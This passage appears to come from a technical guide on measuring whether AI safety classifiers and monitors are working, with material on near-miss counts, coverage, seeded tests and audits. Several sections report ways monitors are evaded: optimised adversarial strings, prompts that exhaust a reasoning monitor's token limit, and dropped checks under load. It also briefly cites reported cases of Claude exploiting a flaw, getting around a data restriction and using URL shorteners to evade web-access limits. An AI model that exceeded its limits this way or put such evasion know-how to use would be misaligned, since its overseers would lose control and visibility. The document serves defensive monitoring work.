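On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches is unknown, because nobody knows how many the stronger classifier missed, so Prothom Alo is wrong to present the 78% as that share. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and all its flags are correct, self-assessment catches at least 62% of harmful conversations (78% of 80%). It catches at most 82%, which would require it to catch everything the stronger classifier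 misses.

A false-positive rate of 1% is high for human review. At that rate, the invented chat service in the earlier examples would produce about 10,000 false flags a day and fewer than 100 correct ones. Anthropic looks for many kinds of misuse, so its share of correct flags is probably higher, but its reviewers would still need the priority scores to decide what to read first.

The best evidence for the method comes from Zhang and colleagues, who report that it has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. According to Prothom Alo, in August the method detected more than 100,000 cases related to child sexual abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. When the researchers removed examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, the method still detected 90% of these threats.

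Its main weakness is that the same model writes the response and assesses it. A disguise that makes a request look innocent to Claude may also make the conversation look safe to it. Business Today notes that Anthropic expects the system to miss some harmful activity, especially when users try to evade it.

### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that minor events predict major ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. After studying more than 75,000 accident reports, he proposed in 1931 that there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. He concluded that companies could reduce major accidents by reducing minor ones. In 1966, Frank Bird analysed 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies and calculated that there was one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with damage and 600 near misses. Safety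 managers usually draw these ratios as a triangle with serious injuries at the top.

The ratios vary widely between activities. Research on work in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for every serious injury or death, while British data from the mid-1990s showed 2,754 minor injuries for every death. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his files are lost.

The conclusion about prevention is also doubtful. In the oil and gas industry, deaths stopped declining for several years before 2010 even though minor accidents became much less common. Critics argue that the triangle had led supervisors to focus on frequent small accidents and neglect rare, serious ones. The two can have different causes, so a campaign against slips and cut fingers may do nothing to prevent an explosion. Similarly, an operator can halve the number of insults that get past the first layer without making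 that layer better at detecting requests for weapons.

For a safeguard, a fixed ratio is especially misleading because degradation changes the ratio. When the invented service's catch rate falls from 95% to 50%, the ratio falls from 19 blocked exchanges per miss to one. Misses rise tenfold, from 5 to 50 a day, but an operator who assumed a constant ratio would see blocks fall from 95 to 50 a day and conclude that the danger had roughly halved.

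### Confidential reports in aviation

The aviation industry uses near misses mainly to learn what goes wrong. In 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilot had misunderstood an ambiguous response from air traffic control. Another airline had already warned its own pilots about a similar near miss but had not told other airlines.

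The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach everyone. Pilots, controllers and other staff send reports to NASA, which runs the system because it has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before publishing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it and no accident resulted, but each person can use this protection only once every five years.

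NASA cautions against using the reports for statistics because people choose whether to send them, but the reports do give a minimum for how often something happened. Between 1988 and 1994, the system received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude, so at least that many overshoots occurred. If it had received 40,000 over the next seven years, the totals would not have shown whether pilots were making more mistakes or reporting more of them.

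### Weighting by what could have followed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives each near miss a weight. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, analyses events at nuclear plants, such as the failure of a pump. Analysts mark the pump as failed in a mathematical model of the plant and calculate the probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. If a fault lasted for some time, they calculate how much it increased the probability of core damage over that period.

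The commission treats an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission estimated the probability at about 6 in 1,000, so this one event had the same weight as about 6,000 events at the one-in-a-million threshold.

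An operator can weight safeguard events similarly. In this invented example, a harmful request that the first layer blocked had a 0.1% chance of getting through both layers, and one that reached the second layer had a 10% chance of getting through it.

| | Weight | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the first layer | 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Caught by the second layer | 0.1 | 20 | 60 |
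| Total events | | 2,020 | 1,560 |
| Weighted total | | 4.0 | 7.5 |

The number of events falls by 23%, but the weighted total rises by 88% because more harmful requests are reaching the last barrier.

This result depends on the weights. If a blocked attempt had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the weighted total would fall slightly, from 22 to 21. Operators of AI safeguards have much less evidence for their estimates than nuclear analysts, who can use decades of records about pumps and valves, and a new jailbreak can quickly make an old estimate useless. Operators should therefore show the separate counts next to the weighted total.

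A chatbot's near misses may also involve harms of very different severity, from insults to nerve agents. The nuclear programme considers one outcome, core damage, so its probabilities are directly comparable. The operator of a chatbot can multiply each probability by a number for the severity of the harm, but that number is a value judgement, and a separate chart for each kind of harm is often clearer.

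### Why a count rises or falls

Suppose the invented service adds a second layer that catches 40% of the harmful exchanges the first one misses. With 100 harmful exchanges a day, the first layer catches 95, the second catches 2, and 3 get through. The table shows how various changes would affect these numbers.

| Change | Blocked by first layer | Near misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 2 | 3 |
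| Traffic doubles | 190 | 4 | 6 |
| Share of harmful exchanges doubles | 190 | 4 | 6 |
| First layer's catch rate falls to 90% | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| Second layer's catch rate rises to 80% | 95 | 4 | 1 |
| Second layer stops working | 95 | 0 | 5 |

Four of these changes double the number of near misses. In three of them, twice as many harmful exchanges get through, and in the fourth, two-thirds fewer do. The last change reduces near misses to zero, which looks like perfect safety on a chart of near misses, but more harm gets through than before.

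A count can also rise because people report more. This matters even for software with automated monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If staff begin to report every near miss they notice instead of half, the number of staff reports doubles even though nothing else has changed.

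Companies can also become more willing to publish. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data, or used URL-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than incidents it had reported earlier in the year. It published them as part of a plan to report more often. The number of incidents it publishes will therefore probably rise, whether or not Claude's behaviour has changed.

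A count of zero can mean that the detector wasn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The classifiers would have recorded no blocked attempts on these platforms even if contractors had made thousands. To interpret a low count, an operator needs to know that the detector ran and still catches known harmful examples.

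### Keeping the count comparable

Dividing near misses by total exchanges removes some of the ambiguity. The rate stays at 2 per million when traffic doubles, but rises to 4 per million after each of the other changes that double the count. Dividing near misses by the first layer's catches helps to separate those other changes. This ratio starts at about 2% and stays there when the share of harmful exchanges doubles, but rises to over 4% if the first layer gets worse or the second gets better. Telling these last two causes apart requires a direct test of the layers.

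The definition of a near miss, including the unit counted, has to stay fixed. The 100,000 instances that Anthropic found in August could count as 100,000 events or as one customer. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes a monitoring system for business customers that looks for misuse spread across several requests and creates a "Safety Case" when it flags a risk. Counting cases prevents one persistent attacker from dominating the count. But the number of cases may stay the same even if the attacker's requests double, so an operator should track both.

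The chart should also mark every change of detector version. An operator can run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a few weeks before switching. If the old one finds 14 near misses a week and the new one finds 28, the change of detector explains a doubling at the switch. This is particularly important for self-assessment, because the model that holds the conversation is also the detector. Zhang and colleagues expect assessments to improve as Anthropic's models do, so each new model may find more misuse in the same traffic.

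Managers should not set targets for reducing the near-miss count. Staff can meet such a target by reporting less, narrowing the definition or making the detector less sensitive, all of which leave the operator with less information. A target for raising the count encourages people to report trivial events until nobody has time to investigate them. Targets for how quickly staff investigate near misses and fix their causes are safer.

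Small counts also need longer windows. If a service averages 2 near misses a day, chance alone will produce 4 or more on about one day in seven.

### Estimating what both layers missed

Operators can use two layers that check the same traffic to estimate how many harmful exchanges got past both. Ecologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

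Suppose the first layer flags 80 harmful exchanges, the second flags 60, and 48 of these are the same exchanges. The first layer therefore caught 48 of the 60 that the second found, or 80%. If the layers make their mistakes independently, the first layer also catches about 80% of all harmful exchanges. Its 80 flags are then 80% of the total, which must be about 100. In general:

estimated total = flagged by first × flagged by second ÷ flagged by both = 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

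Together, the layers flagged 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different exchanges, so both missed an estimated 8. Even if the layers are independent, the standard error of the estimated total is about 4, so the number missed could easily be close to zero or as high as 16.

With this method, people only have to review flagged exchanges to estimate the number of misses among the unflagged ones. They can't skip that review, because harmless exchanges among the flags would inflate the estimate. If each layer also flagged 20 harmless exchanges, and no harmless exchange was flagged by both, the formula would give 100 × 80 ÷ 48, or 167.

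The formula also requires both layers to check the same exchanges, and many production systems do not allow this. In Constitutional Classifiers++, the second classifier checks only what the probe has already flagged, so the formula always estimates that no harmful exchanges escaped. An operator could run the second classifier on a random sample of all traffic, but a 10% sample of the invented service's traffic would contain only about 10 harmful exchanges a day.

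The assumption of independence is the biggest problem. Suppose that, in addition to the 100 harmful exchanges above, attackers send 50 disguised so well that both layers miss them all. The three counts stay at 80, 60 and 48, so the estimate is still 8 escapes, but the real number is 58. Classifiers often share blind spots, so the estimate is usually too low. Likewise, the 78% figure for self-assessment would be its catch rate only if its mistakes were independent of the stronger classifier's.

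Layers that specialise in different kinds of harm can instead make the estimate too high. If the first layer catches 80 of 100 harmful exchanges and the second catches the other 20 plus 40 of the same ones, nothing escapes. But with an overlap of 40, the formula gives a total of 120, which implies that 20 escaped. Anthropic found that its probe and external classifier were complementary, each apparently detecting things the other could not. This makes them a better pair of defences, but it doesn't rule out disguises that get past both. The estimate is therefore only a rough guide.

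### Episodes ended by an intervention

A successful intervention also hides what would have happened without it. If a supervisor stops a robot that is moving towards a shelf, the robot might have hit the shelf or might have stopped by itself. Yang and colleagues propose reporting this uncertainty as a range. Of n episodes, let k end in known harm and let m end with an intervention that leaves the outcome unresolved. If nobody had intervened, the share of harmful episodes would have been somewhere in this completion range:

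k ÷ n to (k + m) ÷ n

In the example, 500 episodes include no known harm and 12 interventions with unresolved outcomes, so interventions prevented harm in somewhere between 0 and 2.4% of episodes. The lower end assumes that all 12 interventions were unnecessary, and the upper end assumes that each one prevented harm. The operator has to define harm and the length of an episode in advance.

The range covers only these 500 episodes and is not a confidence interval for the robot's long-term failure rate. If all 12 interventions prevented harm and the episodes are independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3.9%. Dropping the 12 episodes would leave no failures in 488 and an upper bound of 0.6%. This would be a serious error because the dropped episodes are the ones most likely to have ended badly.

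The analyst also cannot reclassify an episode as safe on the grounds that the supervisor intervened only as a precaution. Yang and colleagues point out that a precautionary intervention does not establish how the episode would have ended without it. They also warn that records of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car, vary with reporting practice and operating conditions. Intervention counts therefore have the same ambiguities as other near-miss counts.

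The same reasoning applies to a classifier that blocks prompts, since nobody sees how the model would have responded. For text, the operator can often find out by sending the blocked prompts to a copy of the model in a closed test environment. Suppose 12 of 500 prompts were blocked, and the test produces 2 harmful responses, 7 harmless ones and 3 that reviewers cannot judge. The estimated share of all prompts that would have led to a harmful response narrows from 0–2.4% to 0.4–1.0%. The test should repeat each prompt several times, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Even with repeats, the test can't show what the user would have typed next.

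### Near misses in AI incident reporting

Proposals for reporting AI incidents differ on whether near misses count. Sidhu and colleagues compared the main definitions. The public AI Incident Database accepts both harm and "near harm" events, and a mandatory reporting proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also covers near misses. But the OECD's definition of an AI incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" require that harm has occurred.

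California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is a partial exception. Most of its "critical safety incidents" involve actual harm, but one clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer must report it within 15 days, even if no harm followed. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Neither law would normally require developers to report a jailbreak that one classifier missed and another stopped.

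Supporters of broader reporting argue that it would reveal harms that look insignificant one at a time but are severe in aggregate. The main objection is the burden on companies and authorities, which depends heavily on how a near miss is defined. With 2 near misses a day, the invented service would file 730 reports a year, or more than 35,000 if blocked attempts also counted.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely monitor them to detect incidents. They don't specify how to distinguish a near miss from an incident, or whether repeated failures count once or many times. A regulator could reduce the reporting burden by requiring reports only when the estimated probability of serious harm exceeds a set level, similar to the nuclear programme's limit for precursors. Companies would first need an agreed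 way to estimate that probability, because otherwise they could avoid reporting by choosing favourable assumptions.

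## Whether the check ran and what it still catches

Rolling confidence, minimum margin and near-miss counts all come from the safeguard's own output. An operator can interpret them only after answering two more basic questions: what share of exchanges the safeguard checked, and what share of harmful exchanges it still flags. Both have direct measures. The first needs no labels, and the second needs only examples whose labels are known in advance. They are connected by a simple product:

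catch rate = coverage of harmful exchanges × catch rate among those checked

If the safeguard checks 80% of harmful exchanges and flags 95% of those, it catches 76% of all harmful exchanges. Indirect metrics can change because a product has launched in a new country or because fewer people are attempting misuse. But a drop in coverage, or in the share of known harmful examples caught, has far fewer innocent explanations, so these two numbers belong at the top of the dashboard.

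### Coverage and its denominator

Check coverage is the share of exchanges that received a valid verdict:

coverage = exchanges with a valid verdict ÷ all exchanges served

For a safeguard that outputs a score, a valid verdict is a number from 0 to 1 that refers to the whole exchange and arrives in time to act on. (The literature on selective prediction uses "coverage" for something else, the share of cases in which a monitor does not intervene.)

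The share of exchanges a safeguard checked has to be calculated from a count of exchanges kept outside the safeguard. Dynamo AI's *How to Monitor Guardrails*, a vendor's playbook, describes a log that adds an entry each time the guardrail assesses something, so a check that never ran leaves no entry. If a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges and its safeguard returns 800,000 verdicts, all valid, the safeguard checked 80% of exchanges, but dividing valid verdicts by total verdicts gives 100%.

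Operators can find exchanges that the safeguard didn't check by assigning each exchange an ID at the gateway, the server through which all requests enter, and recording the same ID in the safeguard's log. A few minutes later, a script compares the gateway's IDs with those in the log. Any ID without a valid verdict identifies an unchecked exchange, and the operator can count these by customer, language or server.

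Measured coverage also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company monitors its frontier models across "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal ones that use tools. This is a count of settings, which can differ from the share of exchanges monitored. If a company monitored 19 of 20 settings and the last one carried 40% of the traffic, it would cover 95% of settings but only 60% of exchanges. The gateway count must include every platform, because a safeguard may be missing from some of them, as when Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms for almost a year.

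Coverage can fail in several ways, and some of them leave a normal-looking score behind:

| Failure | What happens | Safeguard's own log | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The service stops waiting and goes ahead | An error or nothing | Compare IDs |
| Dropped request | An overloaded server discards the check | Nothing | Compare IDs |
| Missing connection | A new product bypasses the safeguard | Nothing | Compare IDs |
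| Truncated input | The classifier reads 8,000 tokens of a 30,000-token conversation | A normal score | Compare tokens sent with tokens read |
| Empty answer | The software fills in a default score | A normal score | Store the raw answer |

Software can also misread a monitor's answer. In Leong's experiments with language models as monitors, two harmless prompts had stored scores of 5.0 and 1945.0 on a scale that ends at 1. Clipping these scores to 1.0 turned each into a false alarm. A rule that rejects out-of-range values would have counted them as missing verdicts.

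When a service checks prompts and responses separately, coverage should be the share of exchanges that got both checks. If 99% of prompts and 90% of responses have a verdict, that share is between 89% and 90%.

### Reasoning models that run out of tokens

A reasoning model writes hidden reasoning before its visible answer, and the limit that a customer sets on output tokens usually applies to both. A customer who wants a single number back may set a very low limit to save money. Leong tested what happens then with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to rate the risk of 100 prompts, half of them harmful, and reply with only a number from 0 to 1. These are the numbers of valid scores:

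| Token limit | o3 | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

A 16-token limit disabled three monitors because the models used all the tokens on reasoning and returned an empty text. With a 500-token limit, their scores perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

Leong then varied the limit for o3. The probability of a valid score follows an S-shaped curve:

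P(valid score) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀)))

T is the token limit, T₅₀ is the limit at which half of the answers are valid, and k sets how steep the curve is. For harmless prompts, T₅₀ was 46 tokens (95% confidence interval 41–51) and k was 0.173. For harmful prompts that ended in a string of characters optimised to fool a classifier, T₅₀ was 117 tokens (104–129). An earlier version of the paper reported 154, but Leong withdrew that figure because it rested on a single data point.

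The gap between the two curves makes partial failure dangerous:

| Token limit | Valid scores, harmless prompts (fitted curve) | Valid scores, harmful prompts (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 98% | 0 of 10 |
| 80 | 99.7% | 13% |
| 125 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 100% |

If the invented chat service used such a monitor with a limit of 80 tokens, and its harmful exchanges behaved like Leong's, 87 of the day's 100 harmful exchanges would have no verdict, yet coverage would be 99.7%, which would worry few operators. Even with a 95% catch rate on the other 13, the service would miss about 88 harmful exchanges, instead of the 5 it would miss if all 100 had verdicts.

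Leong measured this gap only on o3. The harmful prompts also differed from the harmless ones in length and contained the added string, so harmfulness itself may not be the cause. Operators face the same problem either way if attackers tend to send long, convoluted prompts. Anyone who discovered the limit could also write prompts that take longer to reason about.

Raising the token limit helps but does not always restore coverage. Leong retested ten models with a limit of at least 200 tokens. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts, o3-mini failed to return one for nine, and o4-mini for six. Coverage therefore needs to be measured separately on harmful material, because almost all ordinary traffic is harmless.

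### How a default score imitates calm

If a monitor returns an empty text and the software records it as 0.0, meaning "safe", the exchange goes through and most indirect metrics improve. Suppose harmless exchanges normally score 0.05, a confidence of 0.95. If half of the monitor's answers are empty, rolling confidence rises to 0.975, and the numbers of exchanges just below the blocking threshold and of users complaining about refusals both halve. If all answers are empty, rolling confidence is 1.00 and the minimum margin is 0.50, the best possible values for both metrics. Only the flag count would reveal the failure, by dropping to zero.

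Leong presents the "safe" default as a hypothetical. The software in the experiments recorded an empty answer as 1.0 (unsafe), so 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as unsafe. Leong first suspected the models' training before finding the real cause. On a live service, that default would block harmless requests, and users would soon complain. A "safe" default would let harmful requests through, and the users who sent them would have no reason to report it.

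The software should store a missing verdict as missing, leave it out of every average, and count it against coverage. Whether to let the exchange through is a separate decision.

### Coverage under load

A check that works in testing can fail when many people use the service at once. AI in Testing Daily's *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026), a podcast page, summarises load tests from Project Iris, which is run by Reflection AI and the team behind SGLang. SGLang is a program that runs language models for many users at once. With 64 users at a time and the standard way of clearing the server's memory, 18.38% of safety checks reportedly dropped out. With protected memory, a six-hour run that produced 59.95 million tokens reportedly missed none. These figures are second-hand and cover one load level, so they show that the fault can be large and can be fixed, but not how common it is.

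At that drop rate, the invented service's catch rate would fall from 95% to 77.5% and its daily misses would rise from 5 to about 22, assuming harmful and harmless exchanges lost their checks equally often. If the fault lasted only one hour and traffic was even, coverage for the day would still be 99.2%, so coverage should have its own per-minute graph.

*New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) describes related faults. Researchers at the University of Maryland sent overlapping requests to SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, and found 16 vulnerabilities, 10 of which the developers confirmed. Some froze the server under particular traffic conditions, and others corrupted the responses to unrelated requests. They appeared only when several valid requests interacted, so tests that send one request at a time would have missed them. The study was about serving software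 in general, but many safeguards are language models that run on such software. If a safeguard returned a corrupted score that was still between 0 and 1, coverage would not reveal the fault, because the verdict would look valid. Detecting it requires running the safeguard on an example whose correct verdict is already known.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test sends a known harmful example through the live safeguard to see whether it raises a flag. Testing a copy of the classifier offline is easier, but it cannot detect a wrong threshold in the live configuration, a missing connection or a default score. A seeded test can detect all of these if it takes the same route as a user's request:

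1. A script draws an example from a pool sorted by type of harm, language and disguise.
2. A test account sends it at a random time of day. To test a check on responses, the script submits a stored harmful response so that the model does not have to write a new one.
3. The gateway records the ID of the test in a separate file that the classifier cannot read.
4. The script records whether the safeguard flagged the example, passed it with a score below the threshold, or gave no valid verdict.

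Counting missing verdicts separately from passes helps to locate a fault. If 200 test examples produce 160 flags, 8 passes and 32 missing verdicts, the catch rate is 80% overall but 95% among the 168 examples that got a verdict. The classifier is working, so the engineers should look at timeouts and dropped requests. If all 200 examples get a verdict and 40 pass, the catch rate is also 80%, but the problem is in the scores or the threshold.

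Tests must stay separate from user data. The invented service receives only 100 harmful exchanges a day, so 200 seeded tests would triple its harmful traffic and raise its flags from 1,095 to about 1,285. Every metric for real traffic must exclude the tests, and so must the systems that ban accounts or report users to the authorities. An operator who turns a real conversation into a test should first remove anything that identifies the user.

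Public datasets can supply the first examples. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests guardrails on sets that include WildGuardTest, with about 1,725 labelled items, and ToxicChat, with about 5,100 real user prompts. The Project Iris collection contains 1,500 human-written conversations in 15 risk areas, but they are all in English, which is a real limitation. In one of Leong's tests, GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of 49 harmful prompts in English (84%) and 31 of 49 in Spanish (63%). For a service with equal amounts of harmful traffic in both languages, testing only in English would overstate the catch rate by about 10 points.

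The pool also needs new examples regularly, because attackers move on to other methods and engineers may train the classifier on the old examples. Once the classifier has learned those examples, its results on them are a poor measure of how it handles other inputs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and the same precaution makes sense for a safeguard.

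### What 200 tests a day can show

If the script draws 200 examples at random from a large pool, the number of misses varies from day to day:

| Catch rate | Expected misses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 20 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 100 | 7.1 |

At a catch rate of 95%, a day with 20 or more misses would occur by chance about once a year. If the catch rate fell to 50%, the drop would be obvious within hours, although the daily flag count would change by only 1.4 standard deviations.

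A safeguard that misses nothing in testing may still have a nonzero miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 tests and a p of 1%, that probability is 5%, so 300 tests without a miss put an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate, with 95% confidence. In general, the limit is about 3 ÷ n. The same calculation applies to false positives. Two of Leong's models flagged none of 1,000 harmless prompts, which gives a limit of 0.30%. Leong reports 0.37% because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval.

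These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests make 300 tests, but if the classifier recognises a request, it may catch all thirty versions. The results then provide an amount of evidence closer to that from ten independent tests than from 300.

Running the same small set of examples every day is the quickest way to notice a bad update. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score will miss the same examples each time, so a single new miss means that something has changed. Random draws from a changing pool give a better estimate of the catch rate, and a service can run both.

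### Known examples and new attacks

Leong's results support the objection that testing a safeguard with known examples reveals little about how it will handle new attacks. One safety classifier missed only 1% of jailbreaks built from templates, a kind it had seen in training, so an operator who seeded only those would have measured a 99% catch rate. But an algorithm that optimised a string of characters against the same classifier got 47% of prompts past it.

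The objection is correct about good results, but a bad result is still informative. Most of the faults described so far, from a shifted score to a dropped check, affect old examples as well as new ones. If the safeguard caught an example yesterday and misses it today, it has become worse, whatever attackers are doing. Seeded tests can detect this decline before an incident reveals it.

Operators can partly measure performance on new attacks by recording a first-attempt catch rate. When red-teamers, staff or outside researchers report a new method, the script runs examples of it through the safeguard before any engineer trains the classifier on them. If the safeguard catches 96% of last year's examples and 70% of this month's on the first attempt, the 70% is the better estimate of how it will perform against next month's attacks. OpenAI goes further when testing its internal containment systems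 by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet or communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. Attackers that adapt can find weaknesses that a fixed pool of examples misses, but only those their own methods can reach.

### Labelled audits

In an audit, people look for misses in real traffic by reading a sample of exchanges that the safeguard let through and labeling each one as harmful or harmless. The random sample of 1,000 a day described earlier yields a miss about once in 200 days at launch and once in 20 after the degradation, so the operator would need most of a year to notice the change.

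Stratified sampling makes better use of the same 1,000 reviews. The operator divides the passed exchanges into groups, called strata, and reviews a much larger share of the risky ones. In this invented example, the strata come from the safeguard's own scores:

| Score | Passed exchanges | Reviewed | Misses at launch / degraded | Expected finds at launch / degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.50 | 2,000 | 600 | 3 / 30 | 0.9 / 9 |
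| 0.05–0.20 | 47,000 | 300 | 1 / 10 | 0.006 / 0.06 |
| Below 0.05 | 950,000 | 100 | 1 / 10 | 0.0001 / 0.001 |

Reviewers now find about one miss a day at launch and nine after the degradation, so the change is visible within a few days.

The raw result needs reweighting, because the sample no longer resembles the traffic. Nine misses in 1,000 reviews would suggest 9,000 misses a day if the sample were random. The correct estimate multiplies the miss rate in each stratum by the size of that stratum:

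estimated misses = Σ exchanges in stratum × (misses found ÷ exchanges reviewed)

In the top stratum, each miss found represents about 3.3 misses (2,000 ÷ 600), so the nine found give an estimate of 30, with a standard error of about 8.

On most days, the reviewers find nothing in the other two strata, and the total estimate is 30 instead of the true 50. Very occasionally they find a miss in the bottom stratum, which adds 9,500 to the estimate. The method is correct on average but useless for that stratum on any single day. Even a month of reviews there, 3,000 in total, without finding a miss would only show that the stratum probably contains fewer than about 950 misses a day. Stratified sampling finds uncertain misses efficiently but barely helps with finding confident ones.

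Strata that do not depend on the safeguard's score can reduce this problem. Dynamo AI recommends sampling low-confidence verdicts, unusual exchanges, and enough exchanges from each user group. Unusualness is only a rough guide to where errors occur. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. Strata could also include exchanges that a second classifier flagged and traffic from accounts with earlier violations.

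Exchanges without a verdict should form a separate stratum, so the sample has to come from the gateway's records rather than the safeguard's log. In the example with the 80-token limit, about 2,900 exchanges a day would lack a verdict, and 87 of them would be harmful. That is 3%, or 300 times the share in ordinary traffic, which would make this group the best use of reviewers' time in these examples.

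A slower classifier can also sort exchanges for the reviewers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that are given a written policy, reason about whether a text violates it, and explain their conclusion. The company recommends them where good labels matter more than speed, which is true of an overnight audit. Suppose such a model reads 100,000 randomly chosen passed exchanges from the degraded service, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would send reviewers about 504 exchanges, of which 4 would be real misses. Multiplying by 10 gives an estimate of 40 misses a day, which is too low because the model fails to catch a fifth of them. The audit model also needs a coverage check, because it is a reasoning model and can run out of tokens too.

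Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly label one harmless exchange in 200 as harmful, a daily random sample of 1,000 will produce five false misses, a hundred times as many as the real ones in the degraded service. Dynamo AI suggests using several reviewers to make labels more reliable. A second person can easily read every exchange labeled harmful because there are so few.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

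The catch rate is a proportion, so it does not say how much harm gets through or what the safeguard costs its users. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that do. They developed them for monitors that check perception models in drones and cars, but the definitions also fit a text safeguard. Each one compares averages over many cases:

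safety gain = safety with the safeguard − safety without it

residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the safeguard

availability cost = usefulness without the safeguard − usefulness with it

For the chat service, an exchange can have a safety of 0 if a harmful response reaches the user and 1 otherwise. Its usefulness is 0 if the safeguard blocks a harmless exchange and 1 otherwise. If the unguarded model would answer all 100 harmful requests a day, the results per million exchanges are:

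| Situation | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 95 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate halves | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests double | 190 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 18.38% unchecked and let through | 78 | 22 | 816 |
| 18.38% unchecked and blocked | 96 | 4 | 184,600 |

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unguarded system. When harmful requests double, the safeguard prevents twice as much harm and lets twice as much through, while its catch rate stays the same. In the last two rows, some checks fail to run, and the operator can either let the unchecked exchanges through, which more than quadruples the residual hazard, or block them, which refuses almost a fifth of all harmless requests. Retrying the check or substituting a simpler classifier avoids some of the added hazard and some of the refusals.

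Residual hazard depends on the number of harmful exchanges, which flags alone don't show. Dividing confirmed catches by the catch rate on seeded tests gives an estimate. If reviewers confirm 95 catches a day and the seeded catch rate is 95%, there were about 95 ÷ 0.95 = 100 harmful exchanges, and 5 got through. If confirmed catches later drop to 50, the seeded catch rate helps explain why. If it is still 95%, there were about 53 harmful exchanges and 3 misses, so fewer people are attempting misuse. If it has fallen to 50%, there were about 100 harmful exchanges and 50 misses, so the safeguard has degraded.

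The estimate is sensitive to errors in the catch rate. One day of 200 tests measures a rate of 95% with a standard error of 1.5 points, so the true rate could easily be 92% or 98%, which would mean about 8 or 2 misses. The error is larger if the seeded examples are easier to catch than real attacks, because the estimate then understates the residual hazard. Misses found in audits provide a partial check. If the audit points to 30 misses a day and the seeded tests imply 5, the pool of examples is probably out of date.

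Guerin and colleagues' definitions also allow some errors to count more than others. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them because recall and precision treat every perception error as equally hazardous. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 harmful exchanges have a severity of 0.01 and the other 10 have a severity of 1. A safeguard that misses five exchanges has a catch rate of 95% whichever five it misses, but its residual hazard is 0.05 if all five are mild and 5 if all five are severe. As with weighted near misses, the severities are value judgements.

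Safety gain can be negative, because an unnecessary intervention may cause harm. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there can be hit from behind, and a chatbot that refuses to explain what to do after swallowing bleach puts the user at risk. A catch rate doesn't include this harm, but the safety term does if the operator assigns a low safety value to blocking such exchanges. Guerin and colleagues caution that results apply only to the model and operating conditions tested.

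## Statistical rules for raising an alarm

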